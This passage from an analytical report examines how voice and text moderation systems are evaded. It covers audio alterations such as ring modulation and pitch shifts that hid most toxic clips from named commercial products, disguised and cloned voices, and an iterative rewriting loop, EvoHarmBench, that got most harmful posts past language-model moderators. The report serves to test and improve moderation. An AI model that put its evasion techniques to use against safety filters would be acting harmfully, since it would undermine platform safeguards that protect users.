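| Tremolo | 62% | 12% | 19% | 21% | 75% | 48% |
| Distortion | 18% | 6% | 99% | 2% | 19% | 37% |
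| Echo | 23% | 13% | 42% | 22% | 68% | 23% |
| Reverb | 83% | 18% | 19% | 12% | 41% | 29% |
| Similar-sounding words | 41% | 27% | 36% | 18% | 65% | 29% |
| Broken-up phrases | – | – | 26% | 1% | 43% | – |

Ring modulation was the most effective at evading detection. It hid at least 60% of clips from moderation in 11 of the 12 combinations of product and violation type across the five commercial products. Dynamic-range compression had almost no effect, with a highest evasion rate of 9%. Distortion had no consistent effect. Nextdata caught every distorted spam clip, while Baidu missed every one.

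An alteration's effect depends partly on its strength, but the researchers report only one rate for each alteration. They tuned the strengths so that the clips stayed toxic and understandable, but that doesn't make the amounts of echo and pitch change equivalent. Compression may look harmless because it was mild. Rates at several strengths, with listeners' scores at each, would show whether a product fails at a lower strength than people do.

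The row for similar-sounding words mixes evasion with ordinary accents. The team also used synthetic accents to produce these changes in the English clips, and its retraining data included Indian and Singaporean ones. Gladia's 41% may therefore include speech that a player with an Indian accent would produce without trying to evade moderation.

Volume is missing from the results, although it was one of the 14 classes. The team also didn't try to break up English phrases, which it found hard to do at scale.

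### Averages that hide the worst cases

The abstract says that MTAM reaches error finding rates of "up to" 38.6% for Gladia, 18.3% for AssemblyAI, and so on. The body of the paper gives the same figures as averages. The highest rates are far above them:

| | Average given by the researchers | Simple average of the published rates | Highest rate for one alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladia | 38.6% | 34.8% | 96.7% |
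| AssemblyAI | 18.3% | 16.0% | 75.8% |
| Baidu | 35.1% | 34.9% | 100% |
| Nextdata | 16.7% | 15.4% | 96.9% |
| Tencent | 51.1% | 46.1% | 100% |
| Open model | 45.7% or 49.3% | 41.7% | 100% |

AssemblyAI missed 76% of the ring-modulated sexual clips. Someone who read only the abstract might conclude that it misses at most 18% of altered clips.

The averages are also slightly higher than the published rates imply, perhaps because the team weighted the alterations differently. For the open model, the abstract gives a rate of "up to 45.7%" and the body "up to 49.3%". The paper also says that rates for commercial products peaked at 84.8%, although its table has several above 95%. Beside the 84.8% is a figure of 82.5%, which matches nothing in the audio results but is the highest rate for Huawei's text filter in *MTTM*, so it may be left over from that earlier paper. These discrepancies don't change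 which alterations worked, but the individual rates are more reliable than the summaries.

Some of those rates come from very few clips. All of Tencent's spam rates except the 50% for speed are multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests the team tested 13 clips per alteration, not the 33 the paper lists. With 13 clips, each one changes the rate by nearly eight percentage points. Tencent's 100% for ring modulation on spam is therefore less certain than Baidu's 98% for distortion on sexual content, which fits 95 of 97 clips.

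The rates also exclude clips that a product missed before they were altered. Tencent's product caught only 53 of the 100 unaltered sexual clips and 33 of the 100 unaltered spam clips.

### Why the products fail differently

Language explains some, but not most, of the differences between the systems. Gladia and AssemblyAI were both tested in English, yet with reverb, 83% of clips evaded Gladia and 18% evaded AssemblyAI. Baidu and Nextdata were both tested in Chinese, and with distortion, 99% of clips evaded Baidu and 2% evaded Nextdata.

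A better explanation is that each alteration breaks a different stage of the system. In a transcript-based system, ring modulation probably makes the recogniser output the wrong words or none. AssemblyAI's *Content Moderation + Profanity Filtering* says the product returns the text that triggered each flag, so its moderation appears to depend on the transcript. The product's low rates for noise, pitch and speed suggest that its recogniser handles those changes well.

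Similar-sounding words cause the opposite problem. If the synthetic voice says a harmless word that sounds like an insult, an accurate recogniser transcribes it correctly, and the system reaches the wrong verdict. A more accurate recogniser wouldn't help, and might do worse than a less accurate one that infers the insult from context. The text classifier has to detect that the harmless word makes no sense in the sentence, as a teammate would.

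Baidu missed 98% to 100% of the distorted clips on all three kinds of violation, which suggests a single fault. If distortion only made words harder to recognise, some clips should still have reached the classifier, as they did with every other product. Baidu's system may be discarding the sound early, for example because its speech detector mistakes it for noise. A similar fault may explain why the left-right position of a voice hid half of the insulting clips from Baidu but none from Nextdata. A system that handles stereo badly could lose part of the speech, and combining the two channels properly would fix that. These explanations are guesses, but Baidu could check them quickly by looking at what each stage produced for the missed clips.

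Tencent's product appears to check both transcripts and the sounds themselves. Tencent Cloud says that it finds spam advertisements by converting audio to text, and that it also detects audio with sexual implications, such as ASMR. Its API documentation on pkg.go.dev lists transcript results separately from results for sexual sounds. MTAM's clips were sentences read by a synthesiser, so they contained little for the sound detector to find. Tencent may therefore do better on real sexual audio than its 46% average suggests, while its spam results should depend mainly on the transcript.

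The open model has different weaknesses from the English transcript-based products. Changing the speed hid 76% of clips from it but only 2% or 3% from AssemblyAI and Gladia. Roblox trained the open model on its own voice chat, where few people would have sounded sped up or unusually deep, so it may have learned how abuse sounds only at a normal speed and pitch. Large speech recognisers learn from a much wider range of recordings. Skipping the transcript removes one source of error but does not make a system robust to distortion.

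The threshold also matters, because a clip that scores just above it can escape after a small drop in score. The open model caught 94 of the 100 plain insults and 71 of the 100 plain sexual clips, and then missed an average of 31% of the altered insults and 52% of the altered sexual clips. This is consistent with the sexual clips having scored closer to the threshold before they were altered. Nextdata doesn't follow this pattern. It caught fewer than half of the plain spam clips, but alterations hid only 14% of those on average.

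A vendor can also reduce its error finding rate just by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. MTAM doesn't report false positive rates for the commercial products, so its results can show where each product is weak but not which one is best.

### Is voice harder to disguise than text?

Baidu is the most direct check of Modulate's comparison, because *MTTM* tested Baidu's text filter in much the same way as its voice filter was tested. The simple average of Baidu's error finding rates was about 27% for text and 35% for voice. The two studies used different sentences and alterations, and Baidu may have changed its software in between, so the gap is imprecise. But it does not support the idea that voice moderation is harder to evade than text moderation.

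Two of Pappas's own examples, mispronunciation and punctuation, also have close counterparts in the studies. Replacing words with similar-sounding ones hid 37% of violations from Baidu's text filter and 36% from its voice moderation. Pappas compares punctuation to a conspicuous pause in the middle of a word. Splitting words with spaces or inserting unusual characters hid no violations from Baidu's text filter, but breaking up spoken phrases with pauses and repetition hid 26% from its voice moderation.

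*MTTM* suggests a likely reason for the success with text. Baidu holds a patent on a method that removes unusual characters and converts odd forms of writing to normal ones before the filter scores the text. A voice system could do something similar by removing pauses and repeated words from the transcript. Nextdata, which missed only 1% of the broken-up phrases, may already do so.

The ratings also count against Pappas's argument that altered speech is harder for people to follow than altered text. Annotators rated the altered clips 4.91 for toxicity, and the altered text in the earlier study 4.51. The two studies used different annotators, and the written sentences had other problems, but the difference is the opposite of what Modulate would expect.

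MTAM can't show how ToxMod itself would have done. Modulate's *Voice Chat Moderation Is More Than Mere Transcription* describes a system whose first check runs on the player's own device, and Modulate says that its later analysis also uses tone and context. Tone might reveal a hostile player whose words are hard to make out, but an effect that removes the signs of anger the first check relies on might mislead the system. AWS's *Transcribe Toxicity Detection*, which MTAM didn't cover either, combines features of the sound and transcript with the context of the conversation into one score. In principle, such a system can catch a clip when only one of its sources of evidence has been damaged, but there are no public error finding rates for it either.

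Modulate's claim therefore does not hold for voice in general, at least in file-based tests of synthetic speech. It could still be true of live chat with ToxMod, where a player needs a voice effect that runs in real time and that teammates will tolerate. A studio considering the product could settle this by asking Modulate for error rates on altered speech, along with listeners' scores for the same clips.

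Pappas also says in the slides that abuse in voice chat is obvious partly because platforms haven't moderated it. As moderation spreads, players have more to gain from learning to disguise what they say.

### Comparison with optimised attacks

MTAM's alterations are the same for every clip. An optimised attack instead searches for a change that fools a particular model on a particular recording. Some of these attacks require full access to the model. They calculate how each small change in the sound would affect the score, then make the changes that lower it most. Others work without that access, by repeatedly altering a clip, submitting it and checking the model's answer.

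Wang and colleagues compared both kinds with MTAM on an English and a Chinese research model:

| | English model | Chinese model | Average queries per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with full access | 79% to 91% | 86% to 89% | 4 to 10 |
| Attacks that see only the answers | 11% to 35% | 25% to 30% | 10 to 25 |
| MTAM | 57% | 41% | 1 |

The attacks worked by far the best with full access to the model, which anyone can get when a model is downloadable, as Roblox's is. A platform can reduce the risk by privately retraining the model and setting its own thresholds, because an attack fitted to the public version may not work on the private one. For users of closed commercial products, who lack this access, the researchers conclude that simple alterations expose more errors with less effort than the attacks do.

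That conclusion may be too favourable to MTAM. The researchers stopped the attacks that rely only on a system's answers after about ten rounds, but such methods normally need far more attempts to find a good change. MTAM's count of one query also excludes the search the researchers ran beforehand to choose the strength of each alteration. The 57% average also differs from the 41.7% average for the open English model in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why.

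The comparison measures how often a model changes its answer, but a player's altered audio also has to pass through a voice service. An optimised change may rely on fine details of the sound that data compression discards, while a metallic voice effect is likely to survive compression. Simple alterations are therefore probably the more realistic threat to live voice chat, even though they scored lower than attacks with full access.

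### Does retraining fix the problem?

The researchers also tried to repair the open model by training it on altered clips. For most alterations they had 100 clips each of insults, sexual content and harmless speech, but they had more for pitch, which had two versions, and for similar-sounding words, which had three. They used a fifth of all the clips for training and another fifth for testing, with the same mix of alterations in both, so the test set contained about 300 clips of each kind.

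The improvement was large. Converting the published percentages back into clips gives these approximate counts:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Insults missed | 171 of 300 | 22 of 300 |
| Sexual clips missed | 183 of 300 | 18 of 300 |
| Harmless clips flagged | 4 of 300 | 12 of 300 |

After retraining, the model still missed about 7% of the violating clips. Its worst result was with bass boost, where it missed 40% of the insults, or 8 out of 20. This was still a clear improvement, since it had missed all 20 before retraining. The 40% can't be a misprint for 4.0%, because each clip in a set of 20 counts for five percentage points. These results don't support the abstract's description of the error finding rate as "nearly 0%", or the paper's statement that the alterations never deceived the retrained model.

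The rates before retraining appear to include clips that the model missed even when unaltered, which a true error finding rate excludes. Moving a voice between left and right had no effect on the open model in the main experiment, but in the retraining experiment the model missed 20% of the insults and 35% of the sexual clips altered this way. So part of what the model learned from retraining was probably to recognise these synthetic voices and sentences, rather than to handle distortion.

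The way the researchers split the clips into training and test sets may have made the test even easier. If the same 100 sentences appear under every alteration, and the split was random for each alteration, a sentence in the test set has a better than 90% chance of also appearing in the training set with a different alteration. The model could then do well by memorizing sentences. Keeping all versions of a sentence in the same set would prevent this.

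The main limitation is that the researchers tested the retrained model only on alterations it had already trained on. The results therefore don't show how it would handle new ones, which a developer would want to know. Training on eleven of the alterations and testing on the twelfth would give a first answer, but the researchers report no such test. Their earlier experiment with text, in *MTTM*, has the same limitation. Retraining a text classifier on just 300 missed examples cut its error finding rate for every alteration, from between 12% and 81% to under 6%, but the test used the same alterations as the training. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary text barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

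Retraining had a worse side effect on the voice model, which flagged three times as many harmless clips afterward. With only 12 false flags, the exact increase is uncertain, and it may be smaller on ordinary speech because these clips were all altered. But harmless speech makes up nearly all of a platform's audio, and a player with a bad microphone or a novelty voice may sound much like the altered clips. If the false positive rate on such speech rises from 1.3% to 4%, a player who talks for an hour through a voice effect could expect about ten false flags instead of three.

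## How are disguised, cloned and synthetic voices tested?

The MTAM researchers altered clips so that software would miss the words. Voice software can also leave the words clear and change who seems to be speaking. A rule against slurs applies to any voice, but other rules depend on the speaker. Four cases put different parts of moderation at risk:

| Case | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|
| A voice changer hides who is speaking | Bans tied to a voice, and age checks |
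| A clone copies a particular person's voice | Rules against impersonation |
| A synthesiser produces all of the speech | Rules on undisclosed synthetic audio |
| The speaker sounds like a child or a public figure | Rules that treat the same words as worse in that voice |

A clip can fall into more than one row. For example, a fraudster might type a message and have a synthesiser read it in the cloned voice of the victim's relative.

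### Disguised voices

A platform that wants to keep a banned player out could compare the voice on a new account with recordings of the banned player. Speaker verification software turns each recording into a vector and treats two recordings as coming from the same person if their vectors are similar enough to pass a threshold. The software will match different people if the threshold is too low and miss recordings of the same person if it is too high. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes occur at the same rate, and which would be 50% for random guessing.

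The VoicePrivacy Challenge is a competition for software that hides a speaker's identity but preserves the words and emotion. Its purpose is privacy, but its measurements also show which parts of moderation a disguise affects. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 2024 edition. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tests on a live-speech disguise that adds a delay of about half a second.

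| | Equal error rate of the speaker check | Word error rate | Emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| Challenge entry that best preserved the words | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Challenge entry that best hid the speaker | 49.5% | 3.75% | 31% |
| LiveAnon | 32.3% | 4.3% | 44% |

The last column shows average recall over four emotions, so guessing would give 25%. For each disguise, the researchers retrained the speaker check on speech altered by the same software. Even after this retraining, the check did no better than guessing against the strongest disguise, while the speech recogniser made only about two more errors per hundred words.

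A transcript-based system should still detect most abuse in such a voice, but this is an inference, because the challenge didn't test moderation and it tested transcription on audiobooks, which are easier than voice chat. An audio classifier could do worse, since pitch changes alone made the open model miss 58% of MTAM's clips. A system that relies on tone could also lose much of its evidence. Several of the challenge's disguises left software almost unable to recognise sadness, so a light check for crying might never trigger the closer analysis.

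Even on undisguised speech, an equal error rate of 4.6% is too high for enforcing bans automatically. If a platform compared each new voice with those of 1,000 banned players, it would get about 46 false matches per newcomer. Requiring a closer match would reduce the false matches, but the platform would then miss more of the banned players who return. The challenge's speaker check was also less accurate for women, with an equal error rate of 8.8% on undisguised speech, compared with 0.4% for men.

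Better checks recover some of what a disguise hides. A check trained only on ordinary speech had an equal error rate of 48.8% on LiveAnon, and retraining it on disguised speech lowered the rate to 32.3%. Kim and colleagues then used the stronger check from the 2026 challenge, which had first been trained on a large amount of converted speech, and the rate fell to 18.0%. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate contest to build better checks, in which the best entries cut the equal error rate by 25% to 44% relative to the baseline. A disguise's score therefore depends as much on the check as on the disguise, and it soon goes out of date as checks improve.

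A platform may also have only disguised recordings of the player it banned, which makes the player harder to identify. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes a 2024 contest on this problem, in which six teams had to decide whether two converted recordings came from the same original speaker.

### Cloned voices

To test a rule against impersonation, testers have to decide which clips count as impersonations. They usually label a clone with the name of the person whose voice it copies, but the clone may not sound like that person to listeners.

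In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. The pairs used real recordings of 100 public figures and clones made with a commercial synthesiser. When a pair contained a real recording and a clone of the same person, listeners answered "different" 41% of the time. They also answered "different" 31% of the time for two real recordings of one person, so much of the 41% is ordinary human error. Still, a majority of listeners heard two different people in 26% of the real-clone pairs, and the vote was tied in another 16%.

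In 78% of the judgments, the listener hadn't correctly named the speaker of the first recording. People match familiar voices more reliably than unfamiliar ones, so a celebrity's fans or a victim's family might respond differently.

The correct label for a test clip depends on the platform's rule. If the rule bans cloning people without permission, the label should record whose recordings were used to make the clone, even if the clone is poor. If it bans misleading impersonation, the label should record whom listeners think they hear. Under that rule, labelling clips only by source would wrongly penalise a system for passing clones that listeners don't mistake for the person.

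Speaker verification doesn't settle the question either. The best of the 11 speech models that Tang and Groh tested explained 61% of the non-random variation in listeners' judgments. In *InterBias-SV* (2026), 12 speaker models had an average equal error rate of 24% on pairs of real recordings. When one recording was synthetic, the average rose to 43–53%, depending on the synthesiser and which recording was synthetic, so the similarity scores carried little information.

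### Voices that sound younger or older

Age matters to moderation because platforms restrict who may talk to children and treat sexual content in a child's voice as especially serious.

Fox News reports a Louisiana case in which investigators say a registered sex offender in his forties talked on Roblox to a child who didn't know his age. Roblox says its platform has no voice modulation, but players can run a voice changer outside the platform. The World Economic Forum's *Real-time deepfakes are rewriting the rules of child safety* (2026) says Roblox made age verification mandatory in January 2026 and notes that most online protections assume identity is checked at sign-up. Such a check doesn't show who is speaking later.

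In *A comparative study of generative models for child voice conversion*, Sudro, Ragni and Hain (2025) compared four kinds of model for turning an adult's voice into a child's. The converted voices sounded plausible but were not similar enough to those of the target children. This limitation is only partly reassuring, because an adult posing as a child doesn't need to sound like a particular child.

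An audio-language model may also judge a speaker's age by the words spoken. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, had four synthetic voices of older adults read lines written for a young child, then asked four live voice models for the speaker's age. GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in all 40 runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live did best, giving an adult's age in 19 of 40. Human listeners put the same voices between 40 and 85 years old. If a platform used one of these models to estimate age, an adult who talked like a child might pass as a child without a voice changer.

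### How AudioSafetyBench combines voice and words

AudioSafetyBench, the test set introduced in *AudioGuard*, covers cases where a voice and its words are harmful in combination. The researchers collected the safety policies of more than 20 audio platforms, including Discord, Twitch and Zoom. A language model extracted the rules, which the team organised into a single list of risks. Language models then wrote things that people might say on such platforms, and speech synthesisers read them in child, adult or cloned celebrity voices.

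The researchers kept a harmful clip only if it met three conditions:

- The synthesiser agreed to produce it, and the speech was natural and intelligible.
- Ordinary moderation of the transcript did not flag it.
- Human reviewers found it clearly in violation.

Three annotators checked the clips, and the team kept only those all three agreed on. The full English set has 13,535 clips. Its spoken part pairs 4,275 harmful clips with 4,275 harmless ones that contain alarming words or sounds, such as news reports and safety training. The team also translated 1,350 examples into each of 16 other languages.

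The second condition makes the test harder, but the results can't show how often transcript moderation fails, because the researchers had already removed the violations it caught. Requiring all three annotators to agree also removed borderline clips, which cause many of the disputes on a real platform.

### AudioGuard's two paths

The same team built AudioGuard, which processes each clip along two parallel paths. SoundGuard, an audio classifier built on a speaker verification model, scores the clip for a child's voice, for each of more than 6,000 public figures and for several kinds of harmful sound. ContentGuard transcribes the clip with Whisper and classifies the text into 15 kinds of harm or "safe".

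Rules then combine the scores. Each rule lists the sound scores and content scores that it needs, and it applies only if every one of them reaches its threshold:

rule applies = (all required sound scores ≥ their thresholds) AND (all required content scores ≥ their thresholds)

Suppose a rule covers sexual content in a child's voice, with both thresholds at 0.5. A clip that scores 0.8 for a child's voice and 0.7 for sexual content triggers the rule. If a voice changer lowers the first score to 0.4, the rule no longer applies, although the words haven't changed. A speaker therefore has to lower only one of the two scores to evade the rule. A platform can reduce these misses with a second rule that covers sexual content in any voice, but it would need a different rule where adults may discuss sex.

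The design lets moderators see which scores triggered a rule, and it lets a platform change the rules without retraining either model.

### What the AudioGuard results measure

On the speech part of the test, a system had to identify both the speaker and the kind of content. These are the shares of clips that each system got right:

| | Content | Speaker and content |
|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 93.6% | 83.2% |
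| Gemini 3 | 93.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-Audio | 84.6% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 82.4% | 24.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 52.3% | 23.5% |

Gemini 3's main problem was naming the speaker, since it judged the words almost as well as AudioGuard did. Its two scores differ by 57.7 percentage points, so it must have judged the words correctly but the speaker wrongly on at least 57.7% of the clips.

The naming task favoured AudioGuard. SoundGuard had trained on a list of names, while the prompt for the other models asked for a celebrity's name without supplying a list. The researchers also marked answers by exact match, so a refusal to name someone from their voice would have been marked wrong. On four outside test sets, AudioGuard led Gemini 3 by only 1 to 6 percentage points. Asking each model whether a clip contained a child's voice or a public figure's would have been fairer, and closer to what most rules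 need. AudioGuard's list also can't protect private people, such as a classmate or a player's mother.

Some of the published scores also conflict. A separate table gives accuracy on the speaker alone, and for every system it exactly equals the combined score. That would require each system to get the content right on every clip where it got the speaker right, even Audio Flamingo 3, which got the content wrong almost half the time. On another part of the test, built with the commercial voice generator ElevenLabs, AudioGuard's combined score (89.0%) is higher than its sound-only score (79.0%), which is impossible if a correct answer needs both. These conflicts are a reason not to rely on small differences, though they don't explain the 47-point gap on the speech clips.

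The researchers also mixed the speech clips at random with ten background recordings. AudioGuard's combined score fell from 83.2% to 79.3%, Gemini 3's from 35.7% to 35.5% and GPT-Audio's from 28.9% to 27.4%. AudioGuard lost the most but stayed far ahead. With only ten recordings and no stated signal-to-noise ratio, the test shows that AudioGuard tolerates some noise, but not how much. The combined score also doesn't separate missed violations from false flags.

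To prepare the text classifier for transcripts, the team trained it on sentences that had gone through a speech synthesiser and then a recogniser, so that it would learn from typical transcription errors. This raised its accuracy on the speech clips from 90.2% to 93.6%, and other transcript-based systems could easily use the same method. The classifier was trained only on English, and its F1 score was 86 in English but between 56 and 69 in the other 16 languages.

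### Harmful sounds without words

Some harmful audio contains no speech. AudioSafetyBench includes gunfire, screams, sexual sounds, struggles, crashes and break-ins. A transcript-based system has nothing to classify in these clips, and a detector that passes on only speech may discard them before transcription.

AudioGuard identified 87.6% of these sounds correctly, compared with 74.9% for Gemini 3 and 72.0% for GPT-Audio. The table of sound-only scores lists 57.3% for Gemini 3 and 45.2% for GPT-Audio, although the two measures should be identical when a clip has no words. AudioGuard's lead over Gemini 3 could therefore be about 13 points or about 30.

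The harder problem for a platform is telling a real event from entertainment. A recorded gunshot is a reasonable warning sign in a voice message, but in a shooter such as Call of Duty, a microphone near a loudspeaker picks up gunfire throughout the match. The researchers took many of their sounds from public sources and sound-effect libraries. The harmless clips in AudioSafetyBench include sirens in films, but a games company would have to measure false positives on its own game's sound.

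### Detecting synthetic speech

A platform might also try to detect synthetic speech itself, whoever it sounds like. Lysikova, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing*, tested nine detectors on RuASD, a Russian dataset with about 228,000 synthetic clips from 37 synthesisers and 147,000 clips of real speech. They then added noise, echo or compression to samples of 3,000 clips. These are the equal error rates of five of the detectors, where the two errors are passing synthetic speech and flagging real speech:

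| | Clean | MP3 compression | Noise | Echo | Echo and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCM-ADD | 14.3% | 18.7% | 29.2% | 45.6% | 51.1% |
| Arena-1B | 18.8% | 19.1% | 44.6% | 48.2% | 48.6% |
| Arena-500M | 19.9% | 17.1% | 36.0% | 31.9% | 40.8% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 22.8% | 27.0% | 29.2% | 33.1% | 36.5% |
| Res2TCNGuard | 37.3% | 32.2% | 33.0% | 33.2% | 32.4% |

The detectors' ranking on clean audio changed when echo and noise were added, so it would have been a poor guide to choosing one for a noisy room. TCM-ADD was the best of the nine on clean clips, but with echo and noise it was among the worst and did no better than guessing. Res2TCNGuard, the worst on clean clips, came first in those conditions.

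Res2TCNGuard is still a poor detector, since it was wrong about a third of the time in every condition. Oddly, its error rate fell when the sound got worse. The degraded samples may have been easier in some other way. Lysikova and colleagues warn that detectors may partly learn to recognise which collection a real recording came from, and noise or echo could change the clues they use to do this.

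Compression mattered too, and its effect depended on the codec. With the mobile codec AMR, Arena-1B's error rate was 13.3% and TCM-ADD's was 37.2%.

Even the detector with the best result on clean audio would raise mostly false alarms in voice chat. If 1% of clips were synthetic and the detector misclassified 14.3% of real clips and 14.3% of synthetic ones, only about 6% of its flags would be correct. Newer detectors may do better. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, most systems in the 2024 ASVspoof 5 competition beat the top systems of 2021, and error rates fell dramatically when teams could use outside data and models. But synthetic speech doesn't necessarily break a rule, so a platform still has to judge the content. In *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two defences for audio platforms, detecting synthetic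 voices and moderating transcripts, and found that both performed poorly against harmful synthetic speech.

The mix of synthesisers also affects a detector's score. The RuASD team aimed for about 5,000 clips from each synthesiser, but one older system, Grad-TTS, supplied 50,108, or 22% of the synthetic speech, while ElevenLabs supplied 306. Missing every ElevenLabs clip would raise a detector's overall miss rate by little more than a tenth of a percentage point, so a platform needs separate results for the synthesisers its users can easily get.

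## What changes when people keep trying?

Wang and colleagues applied a fixed list of alterations in their MTAM tests, but a player who gets a warning can try something else next time. On Gladia, the twelve alterations hid 35% of clips on average, and three of them hid more than 80% each. A player who tried the twelve in random order would go through about two others, on average, before reaching one of those three. If the player then kept using it, the rate that applies to that player would be above 80%, rather than the 35% average.

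### What an evader can learn from

To improve, an evader has to find out which attempts worked. A threat model should therefore state what feedback the evader gets.

| Feedback | What the evader learns | Who can realistically get it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only how listeners react | A player on a service that rarely acts |
| Warnings and bans | That the system or a moderator caught something, often without knowing what | Most players and uploaders |
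| Unlimited queries to a service | A verdict on every clip | An organised group |
| Possession of the model | Exact scores, and how each change affects them | Anyone, if the developer publishes the model |

A player in voice chat usually gets slow and vague feedback. *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (Li, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2024) studied penalties in Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II in early 2023. The milder penalty for offensive voice chat was a restriction, such as a public voice mute, and only the stricter penalty also notified the player. Some penalties came a week or more after the first report, too late for a player to work out which sentence caused them. The Call of Duty team says its response times have since improved, which should deter more players but also gives evaders clearer feedback.

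Chance makes the feedback even harder to use. If a system catches 61% of violations, an unaltered insult goes undetected 39% of the time, and three in a row go undetected 6% of the time. A player who gets away with one altered insult therefore can't tell whether the alteration helped. Players can learn faster by sharing their results with each other.

Text chat gives quicker feedback. According to Roblox's *Why am I getting warnings in chat?*, people who repeatedly try to send messages the filter blocks get a warning first, then increasingly long mutes.

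An uploader has more opportunity to keep trying than a player, but less than an organised group. The uploader can alter a recording without time pressure, post it and check whether it stays up, but may lose an account with each failed attempt. An organised group, such as a fraud operation, can spread its attempts over many accounts or pay for access to a commercial moderation service.

Anyone trying to evade Roblox's moderation could realistically have a copy of its classifier, which has been downloaded more than 70,000 times. Most of those downloads were probably for research or for protecting other services. An evader with a copy can test any number of clips without risking an account, though Roblox runs its own internal models on the platform.

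### Do warnings and bans stop the attempts?

Gleason, Leavitt and Daly (2025), in *In Suspense About Suspensions*, randomly varied the length of suspensions given to about 774,000 Roblox users for many kinds of violation. After a one-hour suspension for a first violation in a month, 27% of users broke a rule again before the 26-day experiment ended. After a one-day suspension for a second violation, 47% did. In the one-hour group, 41.5% of people with at least five earlier violations reoffended, compared with 12.8% of people with none.

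Suspensions didn't keep everyone out either. While the one-day suspension was in force, it reduced reoffending by only 33% compared with the one-hour suspension. If nobody had got around it, the reduction would have been 100%. The researchers conclude that users probably switched to other accounts.

Reoffence rates count only the violations that a platform finds, so players who learn to evade detection are counted as not reoffending. Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) says 80% of players penalised for voice chat did not reoffend. The company's 2025 report says repeat offences fell by 43% in Black Ops 6 and 38% in Warzone. Both results would also look better if more players had learned to get past ToxMod.

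Reports from other players are a better check, because teammates can still hear what the software misses. Li and colleagues compared players penalised within three days of a report with players penalised after a week or more. In the week after the penalty, reports of offensive voice chat fell by 29.8% more in the first group. Muted players can't offend by voice, but both groups had been penalised, so muting alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The study wasn't randomised, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that prompt penalties reduce the offensive speech that teammates hear, not just the speech that software detects.

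### Ten violations in a row

How long a persistent offender can continue depends on whether the system's errors are independent. If they are, then

chance that all n clips escape = (1 − recall)ⁿ

Roblox reports 61% recall for its current open model. If each violation had an independent 39% chance of escaping, the chance that ten in a row escape would be 0.39¹⁰, or about 8 in 100,000. But if the speaker has found a distortion that always defeats the system, all ten will escape, as will any later violations that use it.

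Average recall can't distinguish between these cases. In the table below, every offender speaks equally often, and the system catches 61% of violations overall.

| How the misses are spread | Offenders whose ten violations all escape |
|---|---|
| Evenly across all offenders | 0.008% |
| The system always misses 5% of offenders and catches the rest at an equal rate | 5% |
| The system always misses 39% of offenders and never misses the rest | 39% |

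In the second row, only one offender in twenty knows a method of evasion, but that makes a run of ten escapes about 600 times as common as in the first row.

Errors can also cluster without any evasion, because a person's accent, microphone and language are much the same in every clip. Roblox's published recall for each language gives an idea of how large this effect is. If errors were independent, ten violations in a row would all go undetected about once in a million times in Polish, but 3 times in 100 in Czech.

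### Evasions written by people

Research on how people adapt has gone further for text than for speech. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) tested moderation on altered spellings that people had really used on social media. An algorithm inserted these spellings into toxic English comments, changing one important word in each. Crowd workers then rejected the unconvincing ones, leaving 1,339 sentences.

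Of the systems tested, Google's moderation service, Perspective API, caught the smallest share of the original sentences (81.4%) but the largest share of the altered ones (67.2%). Its error finding rate was therefore at least 17%. A version of the language model RoBERTa caught the most originals, 91.5%, but no more than 55.7% of the altered sentences.

The researchers also retried four evasions from papers published between 2017 and 2019. In those papers, the altered sentences had toxicity scores between 0.07 and 0.27. By 2022, Perspective scored all four above 0.5 and three above 0.7. A fixed test set can therefore become easier as developers fix known weaknesses, even if the system is no better against new evasions.

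### A loop of attempts

NoisyHate is itself a fixed set, so its sentences don't change in response to a moderator's verdict. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built such changes into their test in *EvoHarmBench*. They collected 5,002 Chinese posts that had got past platforms' moderation until users reported them. The posts include abuse, sexual content, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that directs people elsewhere. The team sorted them into 229 groups by similarity of meaning and style of disguise.

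For each group, the test repeats a loop:

1. A language model rewrites all the posts using one shared strategy.
2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a reason.
3. A language model compares each rewrite with its original and scores, from 0 to 1, how recognisable the harmful meaning still is.
4. A language model uses the verdicts and reasons to propose a new strategy, which the test keeps only if the group's score improves.

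The score is

group score = average of (1 if the rewrite passes, otherwise 0) × (recognisability)

In the final results, a rewrite counts as a success only if it passes the moderator and has a recognisability score of at least 0.5. Without the score requirement, the loop could succeed by removing everything harmful.

The moderators were general-purpose language models with moderation instructions. These are the shares of posts that got past them:

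| | Posts as collected | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The figures in the first column are already high because people had disguised these posts to get past other systems. Even if every post that escaped at first also escaped after rewriting, at least 68% of the posts the moderators originally caught must have got through. Abuse was the hardest category to hide, with an average success rate of 62.5%, compared with 91.7% for sexual content.

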